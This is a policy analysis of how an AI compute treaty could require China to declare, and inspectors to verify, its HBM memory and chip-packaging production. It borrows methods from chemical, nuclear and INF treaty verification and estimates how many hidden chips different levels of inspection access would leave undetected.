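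The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also had to cover factories with both civilian and military uses. Its *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires a country to declare any site where a plant handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical in any of the past three years, or expects to next year. The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The declaration gives the owner, the building, the plant's capacity and whether the plant also makes other products. The first declaration also covers three years of past production.

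Two of its features would not work for AI chips. Countries report their production only once a year, and in that time CXMT's HBM lines could supply memory for more than a million chips at their estimated rate for the end of 2026. For domestic sales, countries report only whether the chemical went to industry, a trader or some other destination. A packaging company could answer that truthfully without naming its main customer, as SJ Semiconductor did in its prospectus.

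Nuclear accounting is a better model for both entries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants under a standard agreement, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A country first reports all its nuclear material as of a single date. It then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end, including the date, sender and recipient of each transfer.

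That agreement had a serious weakness, because inspectors concentrated on what countries had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The IAEA drew the same lesson from North Korea. In May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries sign in addition to the standard agreement. It is meant to give assurance about undeclared activities as well.

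The Additional Protocol requires countries to declare much more than their nuclear material. They must describe every building on a nuclear site, outline their nuclear plans for the next ten years, and report on factories that make important equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also ask about places outside a site that seem connected to it. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain that the agency compares all this with other information, such as purchase records. A country that is hiding something therefore has to keep each extra entry consistent with the rest.

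### A declaration for HBM and packaging

The table is a reconstruction of what an annex to Article VI could require. It combines the production steps for AI chips with the declaration forms used under the chemical and nuclear treaties, and its deadlines follow those treaties where they have a comparable entry.

| Part | What China would report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Owner, address, map, purpose and capacity of every memory plant, stacking line, processor plant, packaging or test plant, and warehouse | Within 30 days, then before any change |
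| Equipment | Maker, number and location of the main stacking and packaging machines, and the output of Chinese toolmakers | Within 30 days, then quarterly |
| Opening stocks | Unfinished wafers, dies, stacks, processors and packages, by maker and location | As of one fixed day, within 30 days |
| History | Monthly production, scrap and shipments since the first HBM wafer | With the opening stocks |
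| Monthly flows | Wafers started for HBM, good dies, working stacks, packages, scrap, serial numbers and recipients | Within 30 days of the month's end |
| Plans | Expected output and new lines | 60 days before each year begins |

Many of the sites are already publicly known. The list would include CXMT's DRAM plants and its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, XMC, SMIC's advanced processor plants, and SJ Semiconductor's sites in Jiangyin and Shanghai. It would also include Huawei's own chip factories, about which much less is known. Warehouses are the hardest to list. HBM stacks are small and need no special building, so distributors and chip designers could store large numbers of them almost anywhere.

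The annex would need to define when accounting begins. Under the standard nuclear agreement, full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, rather than at the mine. For memory, a sensible starting point would be when a wafer of HBM dies enters production. CXMT could then leave most of its ordinary DRAM out of the monthly figures. If it sold unstacked HBM dies to XMC, both companies would report the transfer to prevent double counting.

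Finished memory stacks and chip packages are easier to count than nuclear material, much of which is powder or liquid that operators have to weigh and sample. Each stack and package could carry its own serial number. Article V calls for serial numbers only "where available", so the annex would have to require companies to mark each item. The record for a finished chip could then list the serial numbers of its memory stacks, and a stack listed under two chips, or under none, would be easy to spot.

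China would have to declare its scrap in as much detail as its output. In the base case for the end of 2026, CXMT would discard about 197,000 failed stacks a month, and packaging companies about 23,000 failed packages. Some of these might still work at a lower speed, because a part can fail just by missing the customer's specification. Article V treats a broken AI chip as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. The same rule would make sense for stacks and packages. It would be much harder to apply to the nearly 10 million bad dies a month, but China could report those by the wafer and destroy them in bulk.

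With monthly reports alone, a chip finished on the first day of a month might not appear in a report until about 60 days later, by which time China could have made another 180,000. Article VI calls for immediate tracking, and Article V requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves an AI chip. Packaging companies would therefore have to register each chip as soon as it is finished and use the monthly report to reconcile the totals.

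### What counts as HBM

A definition based on the industry's HBM standards would be easy to write, but China could easily avoid it by arguing that it didn't cover Huawei's custom memory.

The American export rule avoids this problem by limiting memory speed per square millimetre. But the rule might not cover the 950PR, and a designer could spread future memory over a larger area to stay under the limit.

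A third approach is to describe the memory's physical structure. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes HBM as several stacked DRAM dies placed close to the processor. This description would cover Huawei's custom stacks, whatever they are called and however they are bonded. It would probably not cover the 950PR, whose memory seems to sit farther from the processor.

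The draft could include it through its existing definition of a cluster. A group of chips needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or total memory (1,280 gigabytes), whatever kind of memory it uses. It would take 32 Ascend 950s to exceed the computing limit, but only 14 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs or 11 of the 950PRs to exceed the memory limit.

The best definition for a production annex would therefore cover both the memory's structure and its use. China would declare all stacked DRAM with vertical connections through the dies, along with any other memory that a company buys for AI chips. Huawei and its packaging companies would report how much of this other memory they received, so CXMT would not have to account for every phone memory chip it makes. The definition would also cover some server memory that uses vertical connections, but a few extra entries would do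 less harm than leaving out every 950PR.

Any definition will need updates as designs change, and the draft would make updating it difficult. The Technical Body can propose new technical definitions, but China or the United States can veto them. The NPT Briefing Book shows that under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, the IAEA's board can change the lists of activities and equipment on the advice of experts, and the change takes effect four months later. Even without a veto, details can take years to settle. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, left open how weak a mixture had to be before a country could leave it out of its declarations. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) was still adding limits for some Schedule 2 chemicals 16 years after the convention took effect.

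### Plants that could switch to HBM

CXMT uses less than a tenth of its wafers for HBM. If China declared only the lines that make HBM today, it could leave out most of the capacity that might make HBM next year.

The two older systems treat unused capacity differently. The IAEA tells countries that they need not declare a general ability to make listed equipment if they are not making it. Applied to memory, that rule would exempt every DRAM plant until it produced its first HBM wafer. By contrast, the chemical treaty requires countries to declare even large plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals, according to the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The purpose is to identify facilities that could make weapons or their ingredients.

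The chemical approach is the better fit, and Article VI already covers plants "potentially producing" relevant hardware. But a broad list could cover much of China's chip industry, since ordinary factories also have grinders and etchers. Tying the list to a combination of equipment would narrow it. China would have to fully declare any DRAM plant that had machines for making vertical connections or for stacking dies. For other DRAM plants, it would give only their location, total capacity and a statement that they make no HBM.

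YMTC shows why the test for declarations should be based on equipment instead of products. It makes flash memory and has no known volume production of HBM, but it already uses hybrid bonding. The smaller DRAM makers JHICC and SwaySure could begin with short declarations and move to full ones when they install the relevant equipment.

China would also have to give notice before a plant switched to making HBM. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country must declare additional planned activity at least five days before it begins. Five days' notice would be enough for HBM too, because a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Since a plant could switch without giving notice, the declaration should include equipment counts as well as production figures.

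### How small a packaging line can be

Exemptions keep a declaration manageable, but the draft's limits allow very few in packaging. A standard packaging wafer holds about 25 chips the size of a 950DT. If 20 of them work, they have 1,920 gigabytes of memory in total, well over the 1,280 that would make them a monitored cluster, so one wafer could supply an illegal cluster. A line that processed 100 wafers a month, tiny by SJ Semiconductor's standards, could make 2,000 chips a month, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

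This rules out an exemption based on factory size. Exempting production lines by what they can do would be safer. A plant that packages car chips and has no equipment for joining a processor to memory on an interposer could stay off the list. A university or company laboratory with such equipment would have to declare it, even if it made only a few test packages a year.

The nuclear rules exempt small quantities without opening a loophole. A country can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and similar materials, but the limit applies to the whole country at any one time. If each laboratory had its own allowance, a government could collect a dangerous amount from many of them. For the same reason, an allowance for test packages would need to be national and stay below the cluster limit.

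Not every small packaging line would need frequent inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires routine inspections of Schedule 2 plants only above ten times the amount that triggers a declaration. Its *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* sets a much higher declaration threshold, 30 tonnes a year, for chemicals the treaty considers less dangerous. A packaging annex could likewise require a short form from every capable line and reserve most inspections for lines that handle AI processors.

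### Why the opening stock is the weakest entry

Monthly accounts depend on a simple sum:

closing stock = opening stock + production + receipts − shipments − scrap

Suppose China had a million stacks when the treaty began but declared only 900,000 and kept the other 100,000 in an undeclared warehouse. The opening and closing figures would both be 100,000 too low, so the accounts would balance every month. If a plant later diverted another 100,000, those stacks would be missing from the next count. Good monitoring can therefore catch new diversions without revealing what China left out of its first declaration.

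To check the declared opening stock, inspectors would have to add up everything China had made and bought, then subtract everything it had used, sold or destroyed. Nobody outside China saw most of that activity. The defective dies are probably gone, and yields changed from month to month.

Even a small error in the declared past yield would matter. Suppose the treaty started at the end of 2027 and CXMT had expanded as SemiAnalysis forecast. CXMT would have started about 720,000 HBM wafers over 2026 and 2027, with 360 million dies. If a quarter of those dies ended up in working stacks, CXMT would have made about 11.3 million stacks. If China declared a yield of 20 percent instead, it would report only 9 million. Both yields are within the range that analysts consider plausible today. The missing 2.25 million stacks would be enough for 450,000 950DTs, or about 227,000 H100-equivalents.

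Foreign memory is easier to check in one respect, because the sellers' records cover most of China's stockpile. Those records don't show how many smuggled stacks arrived later, or how many stacks packaging companies ruined. If China declared that Huawei had used up the stockpile, a treaty partner would have to compare that claim with the number of finished chips.

Records of finished chips are incomplete too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Chips with no identified owner are a more immediate danger than loose memory, because someone could connect them into a cluster straight away. Hidden memory stacks are useful only to someone who also has processors and a packaging line. The opening declaration must therefore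 cover memory stacks, processors and packaging lines. Exempting a small packaging line would be most dangerous in a country with a large hidden stock of memory.

Older treaties also cover past production. The chemical treaty requires countries to declare sites that have made Schedule 2 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, with dates and quantities. They must say where the chemicals went only "if known". The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* also calls for the names of companies that have operated former weapons plants since 1946. Such a history cannot prove that a declaration of opening stock is complete, but it gives inspectors names, dates and totals to compare with other records.

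China's HBM history is much shorter. CXMT was starting only about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, so a declaration could go back to the first wafer, and many of the engineers who made it probably still work there. The standard nuclear agreement requires plants to keep their records for at least five years. China and its treaty partners could agree to preserve production, scrap and shipping records during negotiations, without yet showing them to anyone. At the rate estimated for the end of 2026, each month without such an agreement adds another 30,000 wafers that outsiders may never be able to account for.

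## How would inspectors check the plants?

Inspectors could probably catch large-scale cheating at China's known memory and packaging plants by counting machine operations, checking the scrap, and matching memory stacks to finished chips. Small diversions are much harder to catch, because the memory for a forbidden cluster of chips fits in a pocket. A small packaging line at a secret site would be harder still to find. Most of the methods come from nuclear and missile treaties, whose inspectors looked for radioactive or very large objects.

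### Three ways to cheat

Baker considers how a country could secretly produce AI chips under a treaty by underreporting a declared plant's output, running undeclared machines there, or building an undeclared plant. For each method, he lists checks, most of which have close parallels in nuclear arms control. He offers them as evidence that verification could work, not as a recommended policy, and they are meant for chip factories in general. The table applies them to HBM and packaging.

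| Method of cheating | Proposed checks | Memory plant | Stacking line | Packaging plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | Instruments on machines, purchase records, monitored exits | Count wafers at the via etchers | Count dies at the bonders, keep failed stacks | Count packages at mounting and final test |
| Undeclared machines | Inspections, floor plans, purchase records, monitored gates | Look for extra etchers and plating machines | Look for extra bonders | Look for extra mounting machines |
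| Undeclared plant | Intelligence, suppliers' sales, short-notice inspections | Large and hard to hide | Small, but needs dies from a memory plant | Small, but needs stacks and processors |

### Counting what a plant makes

Baker suggests fitting instruments to the production machines or their power supply. In a memory plant, the best place for them is on the machines that etch the vertical holes, because every HBM wafer passes through these machines and most ordinary DRAM wafers do not. Instruments there would count 30,000 wafers a month at the rate estimated for the end of 2026.

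Counting wafers only at the start of production would be a much weaker check. CXMT starts about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month, so by mislabelling 1 percent of them it could make nearly 12 percent more HBM than it declared.

The bonders on the stacking line place one die at a time, and each stack takes eight DRAM dies, so inspectors can divide the bonders' total placement count by eight to get the number of stacks the plant has tried to make. A packaging plant could have similar counters on the machines that mount processors and memory on the interposer.

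Inspectors could also check a plant's output against its purchase records. Each stack needs one base die and each package needs one substrate, so deliveries of these parts limit output unless the plant has a hidden stockpile. Inspectors would also need the suppliers' sales records, and many of the suppliers may be Chinese.

### How much a false yield can hide

Once inspectors have a reliable count of wafers, the easiest thing for a plant's operator to lie about is the yield. Suppose CXMT starts 30,000 wafers a month, each with 500 dies, and reports that 20 percent of the dies end up in working stacks when the real figure is 30 percent.

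| Monthly account | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 15 million | 15 million |
| Dies in working stacks | 3 million | 4.5 million |
| Scrapped dies | 12 million | 10.5 million |
| Working stacks | 375,000 | 562,500 |

The plant's operator hides 187,500 stacks a month, a third of the real output. After packaging losses, these are enough for 37,500 Ascend 950DTs, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents. In general, the hidden share is 1 − (reported yield ÷ actual yield).

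Neither yield would look suspicious today, because analysts' estimates for CXMT range from 20 to 40 percent. But the false report lists 12 million scrapped dies, and the plant physically has only 10.5 million.

Nuclear inspectors look for the same kind of gap. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls the difference between a country's accounts and a physical count "material unaccounted for". *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016), by an IAEA analyst, explains that the agency evaluates this figure together with its own verification measurements. Some difference is normal, because no measurement is exact.

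Counting 12 million loose dies a month would also produce errors. A 1 percent error is 120,000 dies, enough for 15,000 stacks or about 1,500 H100-equivalents. If a plant's yield is *y*, a 1 percent error in the scrap count changes the estimate of its output by (1 − *y*)/*y* percent. That is 4 percent when the yield is 20 percent, but 0.4 percent when the yield is 70 percent, roughly SK Hynix's level. With equally accurate counts, the plant with the 20 percent yield could therefore hide about nine times as large a share of its output.

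Counters on the bonders would leave less room for a false report. If 70 percent of stacks work, a plant that makes 562,500 good ones must attempt about 804,000 and place 6.4 million dies, but its false report implies only 4.3 million placements. The counters would show the difference, so the plant could no longer claim that the missing dies had failed on the wafer. It would have to claim that they failed during stacking and show inspectors about 429,000 failed stacks, when it has only 241,000.

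Failed stacks are easier to count than loose dies, especially if each has a serial number. But with a 1 percent counting error, about 4,300 stacks a month, or 430 H100-equivalents, could be diverted without inspectors noticing. The draft treaty limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-equivalents. Checking totals alone can't detect diversion that small, so inspectors would also have to track individual stacks.

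Inspectors should watch the plant destroy its scrap after each count. Otherwise, the plant could show them the same failed stacks again the next month. Baker proposes using inspectors and cameras to monitor the destruction of old AI chips, or suggests storing the chips until they are obsolete. Storage would suit failed stacks less well, because a stack wrongly labelled as failed would still be valuable for several years.

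Test logs would make it harder for a plant to understate its yield. The plant tests its dies and stacks anyway, and if inspectors received the results on the same day, the plant could not change them later. Inspectors could then pick failed parts from the log, ask to see them and retest a few. The plant would have to explain any that worked, though some may have failed only because they were too slow for the customer. The plant could falsify the log from the start, but it would need a dead part to show inspectors for every false failure. It might have saved dead parts from before the treaty, so inspectors should also count and destroy the old scrap.

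The last step is to match the serial numbers of the stacks in finished chips to those that memory plants reported. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear material, sending countries a quarterly list of foreign shipments and receipts that do not match. A hidden stack in a declared package would have a serial number that no memory plant had reported. To use the 187,500 hidden stacks without creating such mismatches, China would need an undeclared packaging line that processed about 1,900 wafers a month, nearly a tenth of the capacity SJ Semiconductor plans to add.

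Fast-changing yields also make checking harder, because inspectors have no stable level to compare reports against. Suppose a plant's yield rose evenly from 30 to 60 percent over six months, and each month the plant reported the previous month's yield as the current one. It would hide about a tenth of its output, or 562,500 stacks, which is enough for about 57,000 H100-equivalents, and no single report would look strange. Once yields have settled, inspectors will question a plant that suddenly reports a bad month.

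### How many items to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every stack in a storeroom to find undeclared ones. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, describe a method consistent with the IAEA's. The number of items to check is:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*m*))

Here *N* is the number of items in the store, *m* is the number of undeclared items inspectors want to be able to detect, and *β* is the chance they accept of missing them all.

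If a packaging plant has 100,000 stacks in storage and 1,000 of them have no valid record, inspectors who check 299 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If only 160 have no valid record, inspectors must check 1,855 for the same chance. After normal packaging losses, 160 stacks are enough for 32 of the 950DTs, which together have slightly more computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty allows outside monitoring.

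Krieger and Burr note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula is an approximation. The difference from the exact result is small here. Baker uses a slightly more cautious version, which assumes inspectors might draw the same item twice and gives a sample size of 1,871.

Sampling works best against large violations. In the false-yield example, 1.5 million of the 12 million dies listed as scrap are missing. If the plant had to store scrap by wafer and position, inspectors who asked to see 24 dies chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

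A quick check may miss a well-made fake, so Lu and colleagues combine simple measurements on large samples with more sensitive measurements on smaller ones. For HBM, inspectors might read the serial numbers of thousands of stacks, test the memory of a few hundred and cut open a handful to count the layers. None of these checks would find a stack that the plant had already moved elsewhere.

### What inspectors at the gates can find

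A plant that hides output still has to move it out of the building, so inspectors could monitor the exits. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range and shorter-range land-based missiles. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an American history of the inspections. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and the Soviets went to a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

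The Votkinsk plant still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its canister. The Soviets could not know which canister the Americans would open, so hiding an SS-20 in any of them was risky. A plant making both HBM and ordinary memory would pose a similar problem, and inspectors could open boxes of ordinary DRAM at random to make hiding HBM in them risky.

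The size of the missiles made inspection much easier. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Soviets in Utah checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, so they could ignore shorter ones. Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*, inspectors could still measure vehicles and look inside the large ones, but they could no longer scan them with radiation. The equipment list in the State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* includes measuring rods, tape measures and weight sensors.

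None of these tools would find a memory stack. Each stack covers about 125 square millimetres, so 160 of them would cover about a third of a sheet of A4 paper. Assuming each is no more than a millimetre thick, the 187,500 stacks from the false-yield example would take up about 23 litres without packing material, which is less than a cabin suitcase holds.

Inspectors would therefore have to search people and bags as well as trucks. Searching everyone who leaves a large DRAM plant would be slow and unpopular, so it would be better to search at the doors of the stacking line and the storeroom for finished stacks. Under START, the State Department's *Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* also required the host's escort to prove to inspectors that a vehicle contained no missile when the host said it had none. A treaty could likewise require a memory plant to prove that an outgoing crate contained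 no HBM.

### Undeclared machines at a declared plant

An extra bonder would be the most valuable machine to hide on a stacking line. If it placed 1,000 dies an hour without stopping, it could supply enough memory each month for about 12,600 of the 950DTs, or 6,400 H100-equivalents. But it would need 720,000 good dies a month, so inspectors who counted the good dies on their way to the stacking line could notice the missing ones without finding the bonder.

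*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This would work for CXMT's total DRAM production, but a small increase in stacking equipment can raise HBM output without changing either number much. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a country could conceal manufacturing capacity from inspectors.

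Baker proposes that inspectors compare the building with its declared floor plan, look for secret rooms, and monitor the gates for incoming machines and parts. A bonder or an etcher is much harder to carry past an inspector than a memory stack.

Inspections with little or no warning would also help. Under the standard nuclear agreement, countries had 24 hours' notice of some inspections, but the Additional Protocol cuts this to two hours or less. The IAEA also uses "mailbox declarations", in which a plant sends figures to a secure electronic mailbox as it works, often daily. Because the plant has already submitted its figures, it can't change them before a visit, and inspectors can arrive at random and compare the latest entry with what they find.

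Each day, a stacking line could report the dies it received, the stacks that worked or failed, and its shipments. Baker adds that sites storing AI chips could be required to keep them for a minimum time, so that an operator could not always claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors wanted to see. A waiting period of a few days would do the same for memory stacks and add little to a production time of about five months.

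### Undeclared plants and challenge inspections

A secret memory plant is the least likely of the three kinds of undeclared site, because it would need a large building and many specialised machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for the construction of new chip factories, and says satellite images and electricity use can help confirm that a plant has closed. These methods are much less useful for a small packaging line, which could share a building with ordinary packaging work.

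Nuclear history suggests that inspectors would depend on outside tips to find an undeclared production line. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned about them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave it exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Foreign suppliers' sales records could also provide leads.

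After a tip, inspectors need the right to enter the suspected plant. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours.

Scher and colleagues' draft sets a much higher bar for a challenge inspection, requiring the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. China could therefore block an inspection of its own site, so the clause would be weakest where treaty partners need it. Under the chemical convention's rule, blocking an inspection would take a three-quarters majority, which in a two-member council means both votes, so China could not stop one alone.

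The draft is stricter once the council has approved an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and during that time foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. A day might be long enough to hide a box of stacks inside the building, but moving a packaging line past the searches would be difficult. But the host and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and the host could use this to delay the inspection.

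Governments may also hesitate to use their right to request an inspection. After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, a US-led coalition waited a week and then launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Baker notes that the IAEA rarely conducts its equivalent, "special inspections", because experts widely consider them appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. Random visits to every plant with the relevant equipment would avoid this problem, because a routine visit doesn't imply an accusation.

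### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors who can verify a plant's output may also learn how it works. They might see which bonding temperatures CXMT uses, where its stacks fail, or what SJ Semiconductor is packaging for a customer. This information would be valuable to Korean and American competitors, whose governments would probably supply some of the inspectors.

Inspectors who know how many wafers a plant started and how many working stacks it made can calculate its yield, so China couldn't keep that figure secret from them. It would have to accept this for a material balance to work. The press already publishes estimates of CXMT's yield, so the company would lose less by revealing it.

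The chemical convention protects other secrets through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. It must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is not being misused. A memory plant could cover the screens that show temperatures and pressures but leave the wafer counters visible. It should not be able to close a whole room without further checks, because the room could hide a bonder. Inspectors could watch the door or ask to send one person in.

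Sealed instruments would reduce the need for inspectors on the factory floor. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A counter on a bonder would only have to report how many dies the machine placed, not how it placed them. China would worry about transmitters hidden in the counters, and its treaty partners would worry about tampering, so the two sides could build the counters together and open some at random to check them. The instruments would still take time to develop, and chipmakers would need proof that the instruments did not disrupt production.

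Test logs contain more sensitive details, but inspectors do not need to read them all. The plant could submit an encrypted copy of each day's log and later hand over the keys only to the logs from a few days that the inspectors choose. It could not rewrite those logs after learning which days were chosen, and the other logs would stay private.

Keeping inspectors at the exits would protect secrets best, as it did at Votkinsk and Magna. But without access to the scrap, they would miss a false yield figure if workers could carry the extra stacks out. Exit monitoring makes more sense for packaging plants, where finished chips are bigger and leave with serial numbers. For a stacking line, instruments inside and searches at the door would be a better compromise.

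Baker is optimistic that governments can manage such concerns, partly because nearly all of them agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is weaker for chip plants, because an inspector on a stacking line could learn something a competitor would pay for, while the location of a missile base reveals little about how to build a missile. Limits on what inspectors see would therefore matter more than promises of confidentiality.

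### Memory plants, packaging plants or both

The table compares what each choice could achieve if inspections at the chosen sites worked well.

| Sites inspected | What inspectors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | Extra HBM wafers, false yields, stacks that leave without a record | Chips with slower memory, and chips with old or smuggled foreign stacks |
| Packaging only | Every AI chip from a declared line, whatever memory it uses | Stacks that go to an undeclared packaging line |
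| Both | Stacks that disappear between the memory plant and the packaging plant | Old or smuggled stacks that go to an undeclared line |

For now, inspections at packaging plants would cover much more computing power than inspections at CXMT's HBM stacking lines. Chips with Chinese HBM make up only about a seventh of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and inspectors at the stacking lines would not count the rest.

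Inspecting memory plants would be more useful for preventing secret production than inspecting packaging plants. CXMT makes nearly all of China's HBM, while at least twenty firms are moving into advanced packaging. Watching one large supplier of scarce HBM is easier than finding every small packaging line that could use it. This advantage will grow as the stockpile of foreign HBM stacks runs out, but it will shrink if JHICC, SwaySure and other companies start making HBM.

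Inspecting both the memory plants and the packaging plants would make cheating more complicated, because the companies running them would have to falsify their records consistently. If the Chinese government organised the cheating, it could order them to do this. Matching records would then be weak evidence of compliance, and inspectors would have to rely on machine counters, surprise visits and physical checks of memory stacks and chips.

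Inspectors could extend the plant checks to data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes visits, some of them unannounced, to compare the serial numbers of installed chips with official records. The proposal was written for American export controls, but under a treaty inspectors could use the same method to check whether chips from a packaging plant had reached their declared owner.

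Staffing need not be the main obstacle. If a dozen Chinese memory and packaging sites each had 30 resident inspectors, the limit at Votkinsk, they would need 360 people in total. Baker reports that the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and that a full inventory of one large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors two weeks.

If negotiators could get access to only two companies at first, CXMT and SJ Semiconductor would be the obvious choices, because access to both would let inspectors follow most Chinese HBM from the wafer to the finished chip. SMIC should come next. Each Ascend 950 contains two processor dies, so counting the good dies at SMIC would help inspectors tell whether someone was packaging chips elsewhere, including chips with slower memory or old foreign stacks.

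## What could China build without declarations or inspections?

Without access to China's plants, other governments could not rule out a hidden stock of chips equal to about 2 million H100s by the end of 2028. Inspections that missed 1 percent of output would cut that to about 21,000. In about two months, even that many could finish a training run a hundred times larger than the draft treaty allows. Searching for data centres would not rule out a hidden stock, because China could spread the chips over sites that look like ordinary buildings in satellite images.

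### From chips to training runs

One formula connects the two limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ operations for a training run and 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster:

time = *F* ÷ (*N* × *r* × *u*)

Here *F* is the number of operations in the training run, *N* is the number of H100-equivalents, *r* is the H100's top speed in the 8-bit format (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second), and *u* is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent for *u*, which they call realistic but optimistic.

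At that rate, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they need two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. If a domestic channel made 1 million H100-equivalents a year and 1 percent of a year's output went missing, someone would have 10,000 of them. Together, these would perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in 117 days.

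| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 10,000 hidden chips could repeat that training in three and a half days.

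Huawei's chips would probably take longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. If Huawei's chips reached only 25 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 56 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and almost eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The delay would give treaty partners more time to notice the run but would not keep it below the limit.

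The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit in 73 days, so a violator would not need hidden chips.

Other proposals leave more room for error in counting chips because their limits on training are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, one with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, one with 10²⁵ and two with 10²⁷. A training run on 10,000 leaked H100-equivalents would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

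### What each level of access would leave hidden

The next table compares three arrangements as if each had applied since the start of 2026. It covers only chips with Chinese HBM, from all Chinese designers. It uses an output of 157,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, 500,000 in 2027 and 1.5 million in 2028, in line with the estimates above. The 2030 figure of 5 million is the middle of the cautious reading of Epoch AI's rough scenario. The 2029 figure of 2.7 million assumes steady percentage growth from 2028 to 2030.

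Without access to the plants, nobody outside China can count any of the output, so the table lists all of it as potentially hidden. With declarations but no inspections, the assumed hidden share is a third, which China could achieve by reporting a yield of 20 percent when the real yield is 30 percent. With inspections, the assumed share is 1 percent, slightly more than China could hide within the counting error for failed stacks.

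The stock also depends on how many chips fail. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that servers need about one repair visit a year for every 16 chips. Even if every visit ended with a dead chip, about 6 percent of chips would fail each year. The table assumes 10 percent because a secret site may struggle to get spare parts.

| Access | Year | Hidden that year | Hidden stock at year's end | Time to 10²⁷ with the whole stock |
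|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2026 | 157,000 | 157,000 | 75 days |
| None | 2028 | 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 6 days |
| None | 2030 | 5 million | 9.1 million | 31 hours |
| Declarations only | 2026 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 7 months |
| Declarations only | 2028 | 500,000 | 690,000 | 17 days |
| Declarations only | 2030 | 1.7 million | 3 million | 4 days |
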